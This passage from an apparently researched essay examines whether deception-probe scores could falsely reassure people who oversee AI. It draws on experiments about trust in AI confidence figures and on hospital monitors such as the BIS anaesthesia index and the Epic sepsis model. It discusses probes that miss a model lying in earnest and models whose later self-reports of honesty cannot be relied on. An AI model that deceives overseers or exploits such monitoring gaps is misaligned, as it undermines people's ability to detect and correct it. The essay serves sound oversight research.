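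The researchers had scripted the suggestions, 70% of which were right in every group. Only the stated confidence differed, averaging 60% for one group of 42 people, 70% for the second and 80% for the third.

Participants first worked through ten practice photos without learning the right answers. They then said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. In the group shown inflated confidence figures, only 11 of 42 (26%) chose "overconfident", fewer than the 14 that random guessing would produce. In the group shown figures that were too low, 12 of 42 chose "underconfident". Most people in both groups thought the confidence was about right.

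Carelessness probably explains little of this. An AI that is right 80% of the time on average would still get seven or fewer answers right in about a third of runs of ten, so even someone who knew every answer couldn't have reliably spotted the error. An overseer who reads a deception score is usually worse off, because they have no answers to compare it with.

The wrong figures still affected decisions on the next 30 photos. The misuse rate, which measures reliance on wrong suggestions, was 28% with accurate confidence figures and 41% with inflated ones. Consulting the AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the figures were accurate, but by only 7.2 points when they were inflated. Figures that were too low made people ignore good suggestions, which reduced the gain to 6.5 points.

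An inflated confidence figure has the same effect as a deception score that is too low, because both make an item look safer than it is. Some probes are also off by much more than ten points. The video probe described earlier gave confidence figures that were 81 points too high on average on new data.

### Warning people about the error

Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with another 126 people and told them, before the practice photos, whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Each participant stayed on the page with this statement for at least ten seconds and ticked a box to confirm they had understood it. Participants also learned the right answer after each practice photo and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end of practice.

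This time 31 of the 42 people with inflated figures (74%) recognised the overconfidence. That is a large improvement, but about a quarter still missed it even though the warning had told them. The misuse rate fell from 41% to 32%, but the disuse rate (how often people passed up good suggestions) rose from 73% to 80%. The gain in accuracy was 8.0 points, statistically indistinguishable from the 7.2 points without the warning.

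People had correctly learned that the AI's confidence figures were too high. But their trust in its predictions also fell, although it was right as often as before, so many seem to have concluded that the predictions were worse too. The wording may have contributed, since its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

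A similar warning beside a deception gauge could lead an overseer to dismiss its alarms as well as its all-clear readings. Correcting the score is therefore better than displaying a wrong one with a warning. Li and colleagues also regard calibrated scores as the fundamental solution.

Descriptions of where a system tends to fail seem more promising than general warnings that it can be wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed how people handle false statements from AI advisers and found the weakest and most mixed effects for general warnings. In one study, a notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people detect errors in three domains in one study. These findings give some support to the "Cannot see"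 line in the sample label for the FIBS probe, which names particular failures instead of warning that the score may be wrong.

Li and colleagues' experiments show that a wrong score is worse than an accurate one, but not that an accurate score is better than none, because no group saw suggestions without a confidence score. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which confidence scores made people's trust match the AI's reliability but didn't make their decisions more accurate. People couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when the answers had similar confidence scores. If answers are accurately scored at 80%, someone still has to find the one in five that are wrong.

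### Two experiments with internal scores

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Before chatting with it, 42 of them saw a circular chart of the personality those instructions were likely to produce, computed from the model's activations. On average, participants had expected the chatbot to be more honest and empathetic, and less sycophantic, than its internal scores indicated.

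People rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7, but those who saw it wrote about as many versions of their instructions as those who didn't, ended up with similar chatbots and felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. They did report more trust in the chatbot, averaging 5.60 out of 7 against 5.13, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations (the effect size, *d*).

These results are only weak evidence of false reassurance, though it would produce the same pattern of more trust without better decisions. The trust result barely reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.042) and was one of ten comparisons. Trust also did not change more in one group than in the other over the course of the experiment.

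The team's next experiment, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, followed the scores through whole conversations and is the closest test of what people do with an internal score. The 246 participants chatted with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, while the system scored six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness.

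To find each trait's direction, **v**, the researchers used the subtraction method described earlier, with replies that expressed the trait and replies that expressed its opposite. The score measures how far the activations at the last token of the user's message, **a**, point in that direction:

score = (**a** · **v**) / ‖**v**‖²

They then rescaled the scores so that, for empathy, −1 was the unempathetic extreme and 1 the empathetic one. The score is ready before the model starts its reply.

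Everyone first had a ten-minute chat without any scores. For a second chat, with a different chatbot persona, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three displays. A control group of 81 saw only definitions of the traits. Another 85 saw a fixed chart, computed from the chatbot's instructions before the conversation began. The other 80 saw a chart that updated after every message, with a history of each trait and a cue marking the largest change.

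Participants rated the six traits before and after each chat. The main outcome was the typical distance between a person's ratings after the chat and the average internal scores during it:

error = √( (1/6) × Σ (rating − score)² )

Ratings and scores both ran from −1 to 1. In the first session, people's ratings differed from the scores by around 0.6 to 0.7, a large gap on this scale. In the second, people with either chart had smaller errors than the control group (*d* = −0.36). If errors follow a bell curve, the average person with a chart came closer to the scores than about 64% of people without one. People with the updating chart also had smaller errors than those with the fixed one (*d* = −0.32, *p* = 0.037). The benefit came mainly from conversations with a role-playing persona, whose scores changed more from message to message.

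By the end of the experiment, people in the control group rated their ability to predict the AI's behaviour 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale, although seeing the AI's replies had not brought their ratings of the AI closer to the scores. Their trust rose by 0.27 points. People who saw a chart showed no increase in confidence, and the researchers infer that the charts tempered overconfidence.

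This is the best evidence so far that an internal score could make people more cautious, the opposite of the 2025 result on trust, but the evidence isn't strong. The rise in the control group's confidence was barely significant (*p* = 0.046), and a significant change in one group but not in another is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the changes. The researchers also recommend that future replications state their hypotheses in advance.

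### When disagreeing with the gauge counts as a mistake

A more basic problem with the main result is that accuracy meant agreement with the internal score. Unlike the control group, people with a chart had seen those scores or an early version of them. For the ratings before the chat, the chart was next to the form, so anyone who copied it would have done well. The researchers treat that comparison (*d* = −0.49, the largest effect) mainly as a check that people understood the chart.

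They argue that copying can't explain the ratings given after the chat, because participants had to judge the whole conversation instead of reading off a single value. That is a fair point, but someone who roughly remembered the chart would still tend to give ratings closer to the scores than someone who had never seen it, even if the scores were wrong.

One participant, P224, asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. The updating chart showed a negative empathy score on every turn, averaging −0.38, and marked a sharp fall to −0.64 on the sixth. P224 looked at the chart but decided to judge the replies directly, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating. This put P224 in the 12th percentile for accuracy.

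The researchers present P224 as someone who ignored useful information, but they also write that the replies seem supportive on the surface. If the score was wrong about that conversation, P224 did what a good overseer should do by ignoring it, yet received one of the worst results in the experiment.

The researchers defend the scores by pointing to their validation. For each trait, they had a language model write 100 sets of chatbot instructions at ten levels of intensity. The internal scores followed those levels closely, with an R² of at least 0.90 for all six traits, so a straight line accounted for at least 90% of the variation. Three people then rated 60 of the instructions without knowing the intended levels, and their ratings were within one point of those levels on average, on a ten-point scale. The researchers also argue that activations can reveal a disposition that the text hides.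 If that happened here, P224 was misled by a friendly tone.

The validation is good evidence that the scores respond to the behavior a chatbot's instructions call for. It doesn't settle P224's case, because the human raters judged the instructions and P224 judged the replies. The scores do have some connection to the text of replies, since a language model screened the replies that the researchers used to find each trait's direction. However, messages written to bring out sycophancy in the assistant persona raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06 on average.

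The label may also be part of the problem. One of the instructions used to define the unempathetic end of the scale told the model to respond with detachment and focus "only on facts". A chatbot that gives practical advice about audiobook work might therefore score as unempathetic and still seem kind to the person who asked. The paper describes two other participants who had long runs of negative empathy scores while asking about personal finance or politics. Three conversations are too few to settle the question, but they are consistent with a score that partly tracks whether the user wants facts or comfort.

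Another case supports the scores. P146 saw the fixed chart, which showed mild empathy (0.08), but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. The live score, which P146 couldn't see, had averaged −0.51 since the conversation turned to finance, so P146 had reached roughly the same judgment from the text alone. The study credited P146 for distrusting the chart only because the hidden score happened to agree with that judgment.

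In the first session, without a chart, the gap between people's ratings and the scores grew over ten minutes of chatting, from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing persona. Either the text misled people about the model's state, or the scores measured something other than the behaviour they saw. Independent readers could help decide between these explanations by rating the replies without seeing any scores. Researchers could also show some participants a deliberately false score, as Li and colleagues did with confidence levels, and count those who reject it as correct.

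### Following an AI that is wrong

Experiments with ordinary advice avoid this problem because the right answer is known. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in a role fairly close to an overseer's. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question a chatbot for as long as they liked, and they knew it was usually but not always right.

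Participants got 55% of the questions right on their own and 71% after consulting the chatbot, significantly below the 75% they would have got by copying its direct answers. They could partly tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but on average they became more confident in both. Consulting it multiplied the odds they gave to its answer by an average of about 4.5 when the answer was right, and about 2.2 when it was wrong.

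The chatbot's direct answer was wrong on one question for each of the 192 participants, and 72 of them still answered that question correctly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot happened to argue for the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. An overseer who sees only a score can't question it, and so can't catch errors this way.

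Further checking didn't always help. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

Extra information from the AI can also raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people difficult visual puzzles and revealed the AI's help in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. When they then saw an explanation of the answer, their accuracy barely changed, at 48.8%, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

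The same researchers tested displayed probabilities in two larger experiments, in which the AI was right on six questions out of ten. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its probability for each option correctly answered only 37.5% of visual puzzles and 35% of logic questions from a law school admission test. Overall, they answered 47% of the logic questions correctly, but would have scored 60% by accepting every AI answer.

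These low correction rates don't prove that people trusted the AI too much. People who worked alone on the visual puzzles got only 24.6% right, so many participants may have doubted the AI's answer but failed to find a better one. An overseer's task is slightly easier, because they can stop a suspicious action without knowing what the model intended.

People are less likely to defer to an AI when they are confident in their own judgement. In the 27-person experiment, each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. But few overseers will have a firm independent opinion on whether a model is lying, so they may have little basis for questioning the score.

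People can also rely on a score that doesn't make them more accurate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, who gave people case files on defendants awaiting trial, with or without a computed risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, but participants anchored on it, and under some conditions their decisions showed a wider racial disparity.

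### Experts doing their own work

Most participants in these experiments were crowd workers or other volunteers with no stake in the task, whereas professional overseers have jobs to protect and usually some training. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suggest this could explain why studies of automation bias disagree.

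One review counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used crowd workers on tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with relevant training but gave them unfamiliar work, such as asking medical students to label articles by topic. Three studies tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs and found much weaker bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on their usual work.

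The pattern is plausible, but the comparison is rough. The three groups of studies that found bias add up to ten instead of nine, and the groups differed in more than expertise. Most studies that found bias asked for predictions about the future, which are harder than judgements about the present. Only 12 of the 41 papers in the review recruited the kind of expert the system was meant to serve.

It is also unclear how far the finding applies to people who oversee AI. Ziadeh and Knoche explain it mainly by motivation, which a professional reviewer should have. But experts in the review could often judge the case directly, for example by choosing a treatment from a patient's data. Reviewers of model behaviour can judge harmful content directly but not hidden deception, so nobody has learned to spot deception by making many judgements and then finding out which were right.

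The difficulty of checking may encourage automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of this bias in computational pathology, notes that researchers first linked it to multitasking but have also found it in people doing a single task, perhaps because the automated output was hard to verify. It describes the evidence on time pressure as inconclusive. Ziadeh and Knoche write that searching through text or images is tiring, and that tired people may look only at what the AI has highlighted. An overseer reading a long agent log with a coloured score beside each step would face a similar risk.

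### From a score to a premature sign-off

A score can cause a premature sign-off only if an overseer believes a misleading reading, checks less because of it, and then approves something harmful. Experiments have studied some of these steps more than others.

| Step | Closest test | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer accepts a wrong score | Li and colleagues, with stated confidence | Deception and harmfulness scores |
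| Confidence or trust rises | Karny and colleagues, with internal trait scores | Confidence that a model is safe after a clear reading |
| The overseer checks less | A few studies of AI advice | Whether a green score leads people to read less of a log |
| The overseer approves | Recchia and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues, with answers to questions | Approval of a model or an agent's action |
| Harm follows | None of these experiments | How often a gauge lets through something that an overseer would otherwise have stopped |

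Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism (suspecting that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). All 18 studies in their summary table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined scepticism. A researcher who records only the final decision can't tell whether someone failed to check the answer or checked it and missed the error.

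Most of the experiments also test errors of commission, in which someone follows a system's incorrect output. Errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, are more relevant here because a false clear reading can lead to them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares West Point cadets with the general public on identifying aircraft, counts automation bias as switching to an AI's incorrect identification and lists the lack of errors of omission as a limitation.

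The AI was often wrong in these experiments, so participants regularly had reason to doubt it. It was wrong on 30% of the photos in Li and colleagues' experiments, 25% of the questions in Recchia and colleagues' first study and 40% of those in Cohen and colleagues' larger tests. An overseer might see thousands of correct green readings before a false one. These experiments also don't show how that would affect a person's attention.

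No published experiment appears to have tested how professional AI reviewers make approval decisions when shown a probe score. More broadly, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, notes that many earlier studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

The closest thing to such an experiment used a detector that reads text. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 students look for failures in a shopping chatbot. Most had no experience with this kind of testing. They worked alone for 12 minutes and with AI assistants for another 12, in an order that varied between students. One assistant, the Detector, read each finished conversation and reported whether the chatbot had failed, where and how severely. The student could then confirm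 or dismiss its verdict.

Assistance helped the students, increasing the share of successful attacks from 4.0% to 14.2%. They also often accepted the Detector's verdicts with little change. This shows that they relied on the Detector, but not that they relied on it too much, because accepting a verdict is a mistake only if the verdict is wrong.

Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems for a living and showed them a dashboard of the students' results. The evaluators wanted to know which attacks the students had tried and whether they could reproduce a failure after a fix. They also wanted to test the Detector and the other assistants before relying on them.

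## Evidence from hospital monitors

Anaesthetists have long used a display much like a deception gauge. The bispectral index, or BIS, is a statistical model that turns electrical signals from a patient's forehead into one number, from 0 for no detectable brain activity to 100 for fully awake. Many anaesthetists aim for a reading between 40 and 60 during surgery. The first version dates from 1992, and researchers have since tested the index in experiments and randomised trials of a kind that nobody has yet run on probes.

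The index is meant to prevent accidental awareness, in which a patient wakes during an operation and later remembers it. *Awareness During Anaesthesia* (Sandhu and Dash, 2009) puts the rate at one or two in every thousand patients. Most of these patients feel no pain, but some do, and some develop post-traumatic stress disorder. Like hidden deception, awareness is rare and may show no outward sign.

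### How BIS turns brain waves into a number

The manufacturer keeps the algorithm secret, so outsiders know it mainly through reverse engineering. *Counting the waves* (Schuller and Ly, 2025) explains the main steps. The monitor measures the voltage between electrodes about 256 times a second, cuts the signal into overlapping segments about two seconds long, and discards those that look like interference. It then calculates the signal's power at each frequency. Common anaesthetics strengthen the slow waves and weaken the fastest activity, and the index estimates how far these changes have progressed in the patient.

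To do this, the monitor averages the power over the last 30 to 60 seconds and computes three ratios. Here P(30–47) stands for the power between 30 and 47 hertz, or cycles per second:

Beta Ratio = log [P(30–47) / P(11–20)]

Normalised Gamma = log [P(40–47) / P(0.5–47)]

Delta Ratio = log [P(0.5–4) / P(11–20)]

The Beta Ratio and Normalised Gamma fall as the patient loses consciousness, and the algorithm converts each to a value on roughly the 0 to 100 scale. If the Beta Ratio gives the lower value, the algorithm uses that value. Otherwise it blends the two, using the Delta Ratio to set the weights. Normalised Gamma gets more weight when slow waves are strong.

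Under very deep anaesthesia, the brain's electrical activity stops for seconds at a time. Once these silences fill more than half of the preceding 63 seconds, the three ratios no longer count and a simpler formula takes over, with SR as the percentage of time the signal was silent:

BIS = 50 − SR / 2

A patient whose signal is silent 80% of the time therefore has a BIS of 10.

The full algorithm uses more than ten ratios and several other adjustments, none of which comes from a theory of consciousness. The developers chose the combination that best fitted the people and drugs they had tested, much as training gives a probe the weights that best separate its examples. The name is also misleading, because bispectral analysis needs information about the timing of the waves, which the monitor discards early in the calculation.

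The electrodes pick up muscle activity because they sit directly over the forehead muscles. In an awake person, muscle produces more than 90% of the power above 30 hertz, the band in the numerator of the Beta Ratio. If a drug removed 90% of the power in that band and changed nothing else, the ratio would fall to a tenth of its value, or by 10 decibels on a scale where readings run from about −60 to 0, even though brain activity had not changed. *Data Driven Investigation of Bispectral Index Algorithm* (2019) reconstructs the algorithm from recorded data, with an average error of 4.1 points. In this reconstruction, muscle activity helps determine the range where the index falls.

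This shortcut does no harm in many patients, because anaesthetics relax the muscles as well as acting on the brain. Muscle tone is then a reasonable, though indirect, sign that the drug is working.

### Awake, paralysed and scored as anaesthetised

The shortcut fails when a second drug relaxes the muscles without affecting the brain. Surgical teams often give such drugs to make it easier to insert a breathing tube or to keep the patient still. Halder, Juel and colleagues report in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures* that 62% of general anaesthetics include one. Yet the studies that calibrated BIS and similar monitors across the range from awake to unconscious typically did not use these drugs.

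In 2015, researchers gave paralysing drugs to ten volunteers who were fully awake. They kept the drugs out of one forearm so the volunteers could still signal with that hand. BIS dropped at once to around 80 and fell sharply again several minutes later. The lowest readings on the two versions of the monitor were 44 and 47, and some volunteers stayed below 60 for several minutes. An anaesthetist who looked only at the number would have thought these people ready for surgery. BIS did not return to its starting level until the volunteers could move again.

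The index's failure is most serious in paralysed patients, because they can't move if they start to wake. Other patients usually move, so the anaesthetist can notice without a monitor. The paralysing drug also removes part of the signal that the index depends on. Sandhu and Dash cite a study of 11,785 patients in which awareness occurred in 0.18% of those who had been paralysed and 0.10% of the others.

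Yoo and Skapars's deception probe seemed to rely on surface features of roleplay. A probe that does this could fail in the same way when a model lies in earnest.

BIS is imprecise even without paralysis. In the original calibration study, about 15% of participants on low doses still responded to a voice at readings between 50 and 60. One person might be unresponsive at 75 while another is responsive at 51. Sandhu and Dash describe a heart patient who heard the saw and felt his chest being cut open at a BIS of 47. Schuller and Ly note that most properly anaesthetised patients may well have readings between 40 and 60, but a reading in that range doesn't show that a patient is properly anaesthetised. They add that two identical monitors on one patient can differ by more than 10 or 20 points, which makes a hundred-step scale seem falsely precise.

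### Separating the signal from its usual companion

Probe builders could copy an experiment by Halder and colleagues, who recorded brain signals from six volunteers in three states: awake and unparalysed, awake and paralysed, and deeply sedated and paralysed. Researchers usually test a measure of awareness by comparing ordinary wakefulness with sedation or sleep. But muscle activity also differs between those states, so a measure can pass the test by detecting muscle activity instead of awareness. Testing it on people who are awake but paralysed shows which of the two it detects.

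The researchers trained classifiers only on the ordinary waking state and the sedated state, then tested them on five-second segments from volunteers left out of the training. Classifiers based on the signal's complexity and on its power above 30 hertz both distinguished these two states almost perfectly. When people were awake but paralysed, however, the complexity classifier labelled 0% of the segments as aware and the high-frequency classifier labelled 1%. A classifier based on alpha power, the strength of a rhythm at around ten hertz, was slightly less accurate at distinguishing waking from sedation, but it recognised 93% of the awake, paralysed segments as aware.

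Anyone choosing the measure with the best score on the usual test would therefore have picked one that failed completely on the cases that mattered. The results for alpha power are less certain than the failures. With only six volunteers, the 95% confidence interval around the 93% runs from 44% to 97%, and the researchers warn that different anaesthetics affect alpha waves differently. They also couldn't confirm that the sedated volunteers were unconscious.

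The equivalent test for a probe would keep the lie but remove whatever usually comes with it. The FIBS team took a step in this direction by matching a liar's denial to an honest one.

### Three trials with different rivals

The case for BIS rests largely on a randomised trial called B-Aware. It included 2,463 patients at high risk of awareness during surgery, all due to receive paralysing drugs. Anaesthetists either adjusted the anaesthetic to keep BIS between 40 and 60 or gave routine care without the monitor. Observers who didn't know which group each patient was in then interviewed them up to three times over 30 days. Two patients in the BIS group had been aware (0.17% of those interviewed), compared with 11 in the routine group (0.91%).

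That is a large benefit, and the patients were paralysed, so the experiment on awake volunteers doesn't show that the index is useless for paralysed patients. But there were few cases of awareness. The *p*-value was 0.022, and one more case in the BIS group would have raised it to about 0.057, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Adding the reports that the judges considered only possible awareness gives 22 cases against 27, which is no clear difference. The manufacturer also lent equipment and provided some of the funding.

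The next two trials compared BIS with a stronger alternative, measuring the concentration of anaesthetic gas in the patient's exhaled breath. Researchers express this in units of MAC, the concentration at which half of patients don't move when a surgeon cuts the skin. In the B-Unaware trial, about 2,000 high-risk patients received anaesthesia guided either by BIS, with a target of 40 to 60, or by exhaled gas, with a target of 0.7 to 1.3 MAC.

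The researchers also recorded BIS in the gas group but hid it from the anaesthetists. According to *Monitoring device fails to lower risk of anesthesia awareness*, a report from Washington University in St. Louis, each group had two cases of awareness. In the gas group's cases, the hidden index had been in the range that is supposed to prevent awareness. Sandhu and Dash note that awareness also occurred when gas concentrations were on target.

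Four cases are too few to show that two methods work equally well, so Avidan, Jacobsohn and colleagues ran a larger trial, BAG-RECALL, with 6,041 patients (*Prevention of intraoperative awareness in a high-risk surgical population*, 2011). In one group, an alarm sounded when BIS left the range of 40 to 60. In the other, it sounded when the exhaled anesthetic concentration left 0.7 to 1.3 MAC.

| Trial | BIS compared with | Aware, BIS group | Aware, other group |
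|---|---|---|---|
| B-Aware | Routine care | 2 (0.17%) | 11 (0.91%) |
| B-Unaware | Target range for exhaled gas | 2 (about 0.2%) | 2 (about 0.2%) |
| BAG-RECALL | Alarm on exhaled gas | 7 (0.24%) | 2 (0.07%) |

The results of BAG-RECALL favoured gas monitoring over BIS, though chance could explain the difference. Schuller and Ly count three cases of awareness with BIS below 60 in B-Unaware and five in BAG-RECALL. Delay may be part of the problem, because BIS averages over time. WashU's *Device no better than cheaper alternatives for preventing intraoperative awareness* reports that the index can take up to a minute to respond when a patient wakes.

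The three trials don't contradict one another. BIS may well improve on routine care and still do no better than a cheap alarm on a quantity that everyone understands. A probe should likewise be compared with both usual practice and a simple alternative. It may show no advantage over the alternative, as when the FIBS probe only matched the model's self-report.

However, some patients receive all their anaesthetic through a vein, so there is no anaesthetic gas to measure. Schuller and Ly think a brain monitor can restore some of the protection these patients lose without that measurement.

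### An alarm or a guide to the dose

Schuller and Ly don't conclude that hospitals should abandon the index. Their advice depends on which decision the number is allowed to change.

Used as an alarm, the index can only prompt more care. The anaesthetist gives an established dose, which includes a safety margin, and treats an unexpected reading as a reason to check the drug supply, the equipment and the brain waves themselves. If the index fails to detect that a patient is waking, that patient has still received the full dose. Schuller and Ly argue that an alarm used this way may be better than none, even if it works only some of the time.

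Using the index to guide dosing can also make patients less safe. An anaesthetist who lowers the dose because the index is low removes the safety margin, and the patient may wake if the reading was wrong. Schuller and Ly consider it unsafe to cut doses to low levels based on the index alone. They accept that a very low reading often means the dose could be reduced, provided the anaesthetist first checks the brain waves to confirm it.

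The monitor makes the same errors in both roles, but they do more harm in the second because the anaesthetist has given something up to rely on the reading. An overseer could use a deception score in the first way, to add checks but never to remove them.

The B-Aware trial complicates this advice a little, because its anaesthetists used BIS partly as a guide. The BIS group received slightly less of some drugs and typically opened their eyes a minute sooner, yet had fewer cases of awareness. But the target range called for a larger dose when the reading was high and a smaller one when it was low, and the trial can't show which adjustment helped.

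The trial also shows what happens when a display depends on somebody noticing it. One of the two aware patients in the BIS group felt a metal instrument in his mouth while the index stood at 79 to 82, which was plainly too high. In most cases in the trial, though, the monitor's alarm limits were off, the default setting.

Schuller and Ly's other main recommendation is to keep the raw waveform on the screen. Electrical noise from an operating table, or the fluttering of a warm-air blanket, can change the index without the software detecting the interference. Someone who knows what brain waves look like under anaesthesia can often see from the waveform that something is wrong. Some monitors add a signal-quality score based on electrode contact and the share of discarded segments, but a good score doesn't mean the index is right.

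Overseers have no direct equivalent of the waveform, because nobody can read thousands of activations per token the way anaesthetists can learn to read a few seconds of brain activity. The nearest substitutes are the transcript and the probe's scores for individual tokens, and only the transcript is independent of the probe.

### What a ward score loses in the sum

Hospitals also use a single number, called an early warning score, on ordinary wards. It is the sum of the points a patient gets for abnormal vital signs, typically up to three points for each sign. Under the British National Early Warning Score (NEWS), staff usually monitor a patient more closely at a total of 5, and should arrange an urgent review or an emergency response at 7.

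Hospitals calculate such scores hundreds of millions of times a year, but the research behind them is weak. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* (Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 95 studies and rated every one at high risk of bias. Of the 84 studies that tested a score on new data, 82% measured how well it ranked patients and fewer than 20% checked its calibration. The reviewers warn that poor validation can give hospitals "false reassurances" about a score. They also object that the total means little by itself and has no obvious link to a patient's actual risk.

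Adding up points hides differences between patients. One patient can reach a total of 5 with five slightly abnormal signs, while another can reach it with severe trouble breathing and a fast pulse. The total also doesn't show whether a patient is improving or getting worse.

Gonem, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration*, measured how much this matters for patients with lung disease. Using records of 31,590 hospital stays, they built a score that also used recent trends, the variability of each vital sign and how much oxygen the patient was receiving. AUROC for death or intensive care within 24 hours rose from 0.857 to 0.906. At thresholds that caught about 74% of these outcomes, false alarms fell from 16.5% to 11.1% of all sets of observations. The data came from one group of hospitals, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

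The improved score is also a single number. The older score lost information mostly before the final total, by sorting measurements into coarse categories and leaving out earlier readings. Designers of internal scores face a similar choice when they pool token scores, and improving that calculation may help as much as improving the display.

Accurate ranking doesn't guarantee better care. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026) summarises 21 reviews covering 343 studies. In emergency departments, NEWS predicted death within 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.88, but the evidence that using such scores saves lives was mixed. One pooled analysis, mostly of non-randomised studies, found fewer unexpected deaths, while randomised studies showed no clear reduction in unplanned intensive care. The overview concludes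 that a score should never be used alone and should come with a set procedure for getting help.

How nurses use the scores may explain part of the gap. Ede, Jeffs and colleagues (2019), in *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*, spent 55 hours observing hospital wards. The two sickest patients on one ward had internal bleeding but had not triggered the score, because their vital signs were stable. The staff still knew how ill they were. On other occasions, patients with abnormal scores got no further review because their score was the same as the previous one.

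The nurses could make up for a misleading score because they could see the patient, the history and the bleeding. They may also have been right to ignore some alarms. An overseer who sees only a score can't correct for a misleading one or judge which alarms to ignore.

### A sepsis score before and after revision

In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes medical-records software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it properly. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays, substantially worse than the developer's figure.

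The dispute was partly about what the score should predict. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) reports that, in earlier research using the standard alarm thresholds, the model's first version caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alarms were correct. If 7% of stays involve sepsis, as in the 2021 study, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 18%. The absence of an alarm would then lower the chance of sepsis only from 7% to about 5.8%.

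In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust with their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. They suggest that the first version may have done badly partly because it used antibiotics as an input. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions could partly have reflected those suspicions.

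The revision raised AUROC at every site, from a range of 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version to a range of 0.82 to 0.92. But the same score still meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, the alarm threshold had to be 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though each system had adjusted the model to its own patients. Using Emory's threshold at Michigan would have missed more than the intended 40% of cases. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alarms were correct.

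Between 97% and 99% of clear readings were also right, but a display that always showed green would have done nearly as well, because about 94% to 98% of the patients in the analysis never developed sepsis. By the rule for clear readings given earlier, the new model's clear reading roughly halves the odds of sepsis. That helps a doctor decide whom to see first, but it is a weak reason to stop checking a patient for sepsis.

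Even the AUROC depends on what counts as one case. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals that had not adjusted the new version to their own patients. The model updates its score every 15 minutes. AUROC was 0.86 when the researchers used only the highest score from each stay, but 0.62 when they tested every hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. In the hourly test, there were about 24 false alarms for each correct one.

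The first method overstates the model's performance, partly because patients without sepsis usually went home within hours and had little time to set off a false alarm. The second is closer to what staff experience. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, perhaps because their hospitals had tuned the model locally. Figures for agent monitors that score every step are ambiguous in the same way.

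Tuttle and colleagues also simulated muting alarms for eight hours after each one, a common way to reduce the burden on staff. AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. An early false alarm could silence a later, correct one.

According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations, some of which may run several hospitals, were still using the first version, four years after the study that found it inadequate.

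### Where the comparison with probes breaks down

Medical monitors and probes share their main statistical weaknesses. Developers fit both to examples that may differ in unintended ways, and a threshold that works in one place can fail in another. But hospitals have several advantages that overseers of AI lack.

Doctors can usually find out afterwards what happened to a patient. The researchers in the BIS trials interviewed patients after surgery, and hospital records show who developed sepsis. These checks are imperfect, because anaesthetics can erase memories of waking, and Epic and its critics disagreed about what counted as sepsis. But they still revealed that BIS missed cases of waking and that the first sepsis model performed poorly. By contrast, an overseer who asks a language model afterwards whether it was lying can't rely on its answer.

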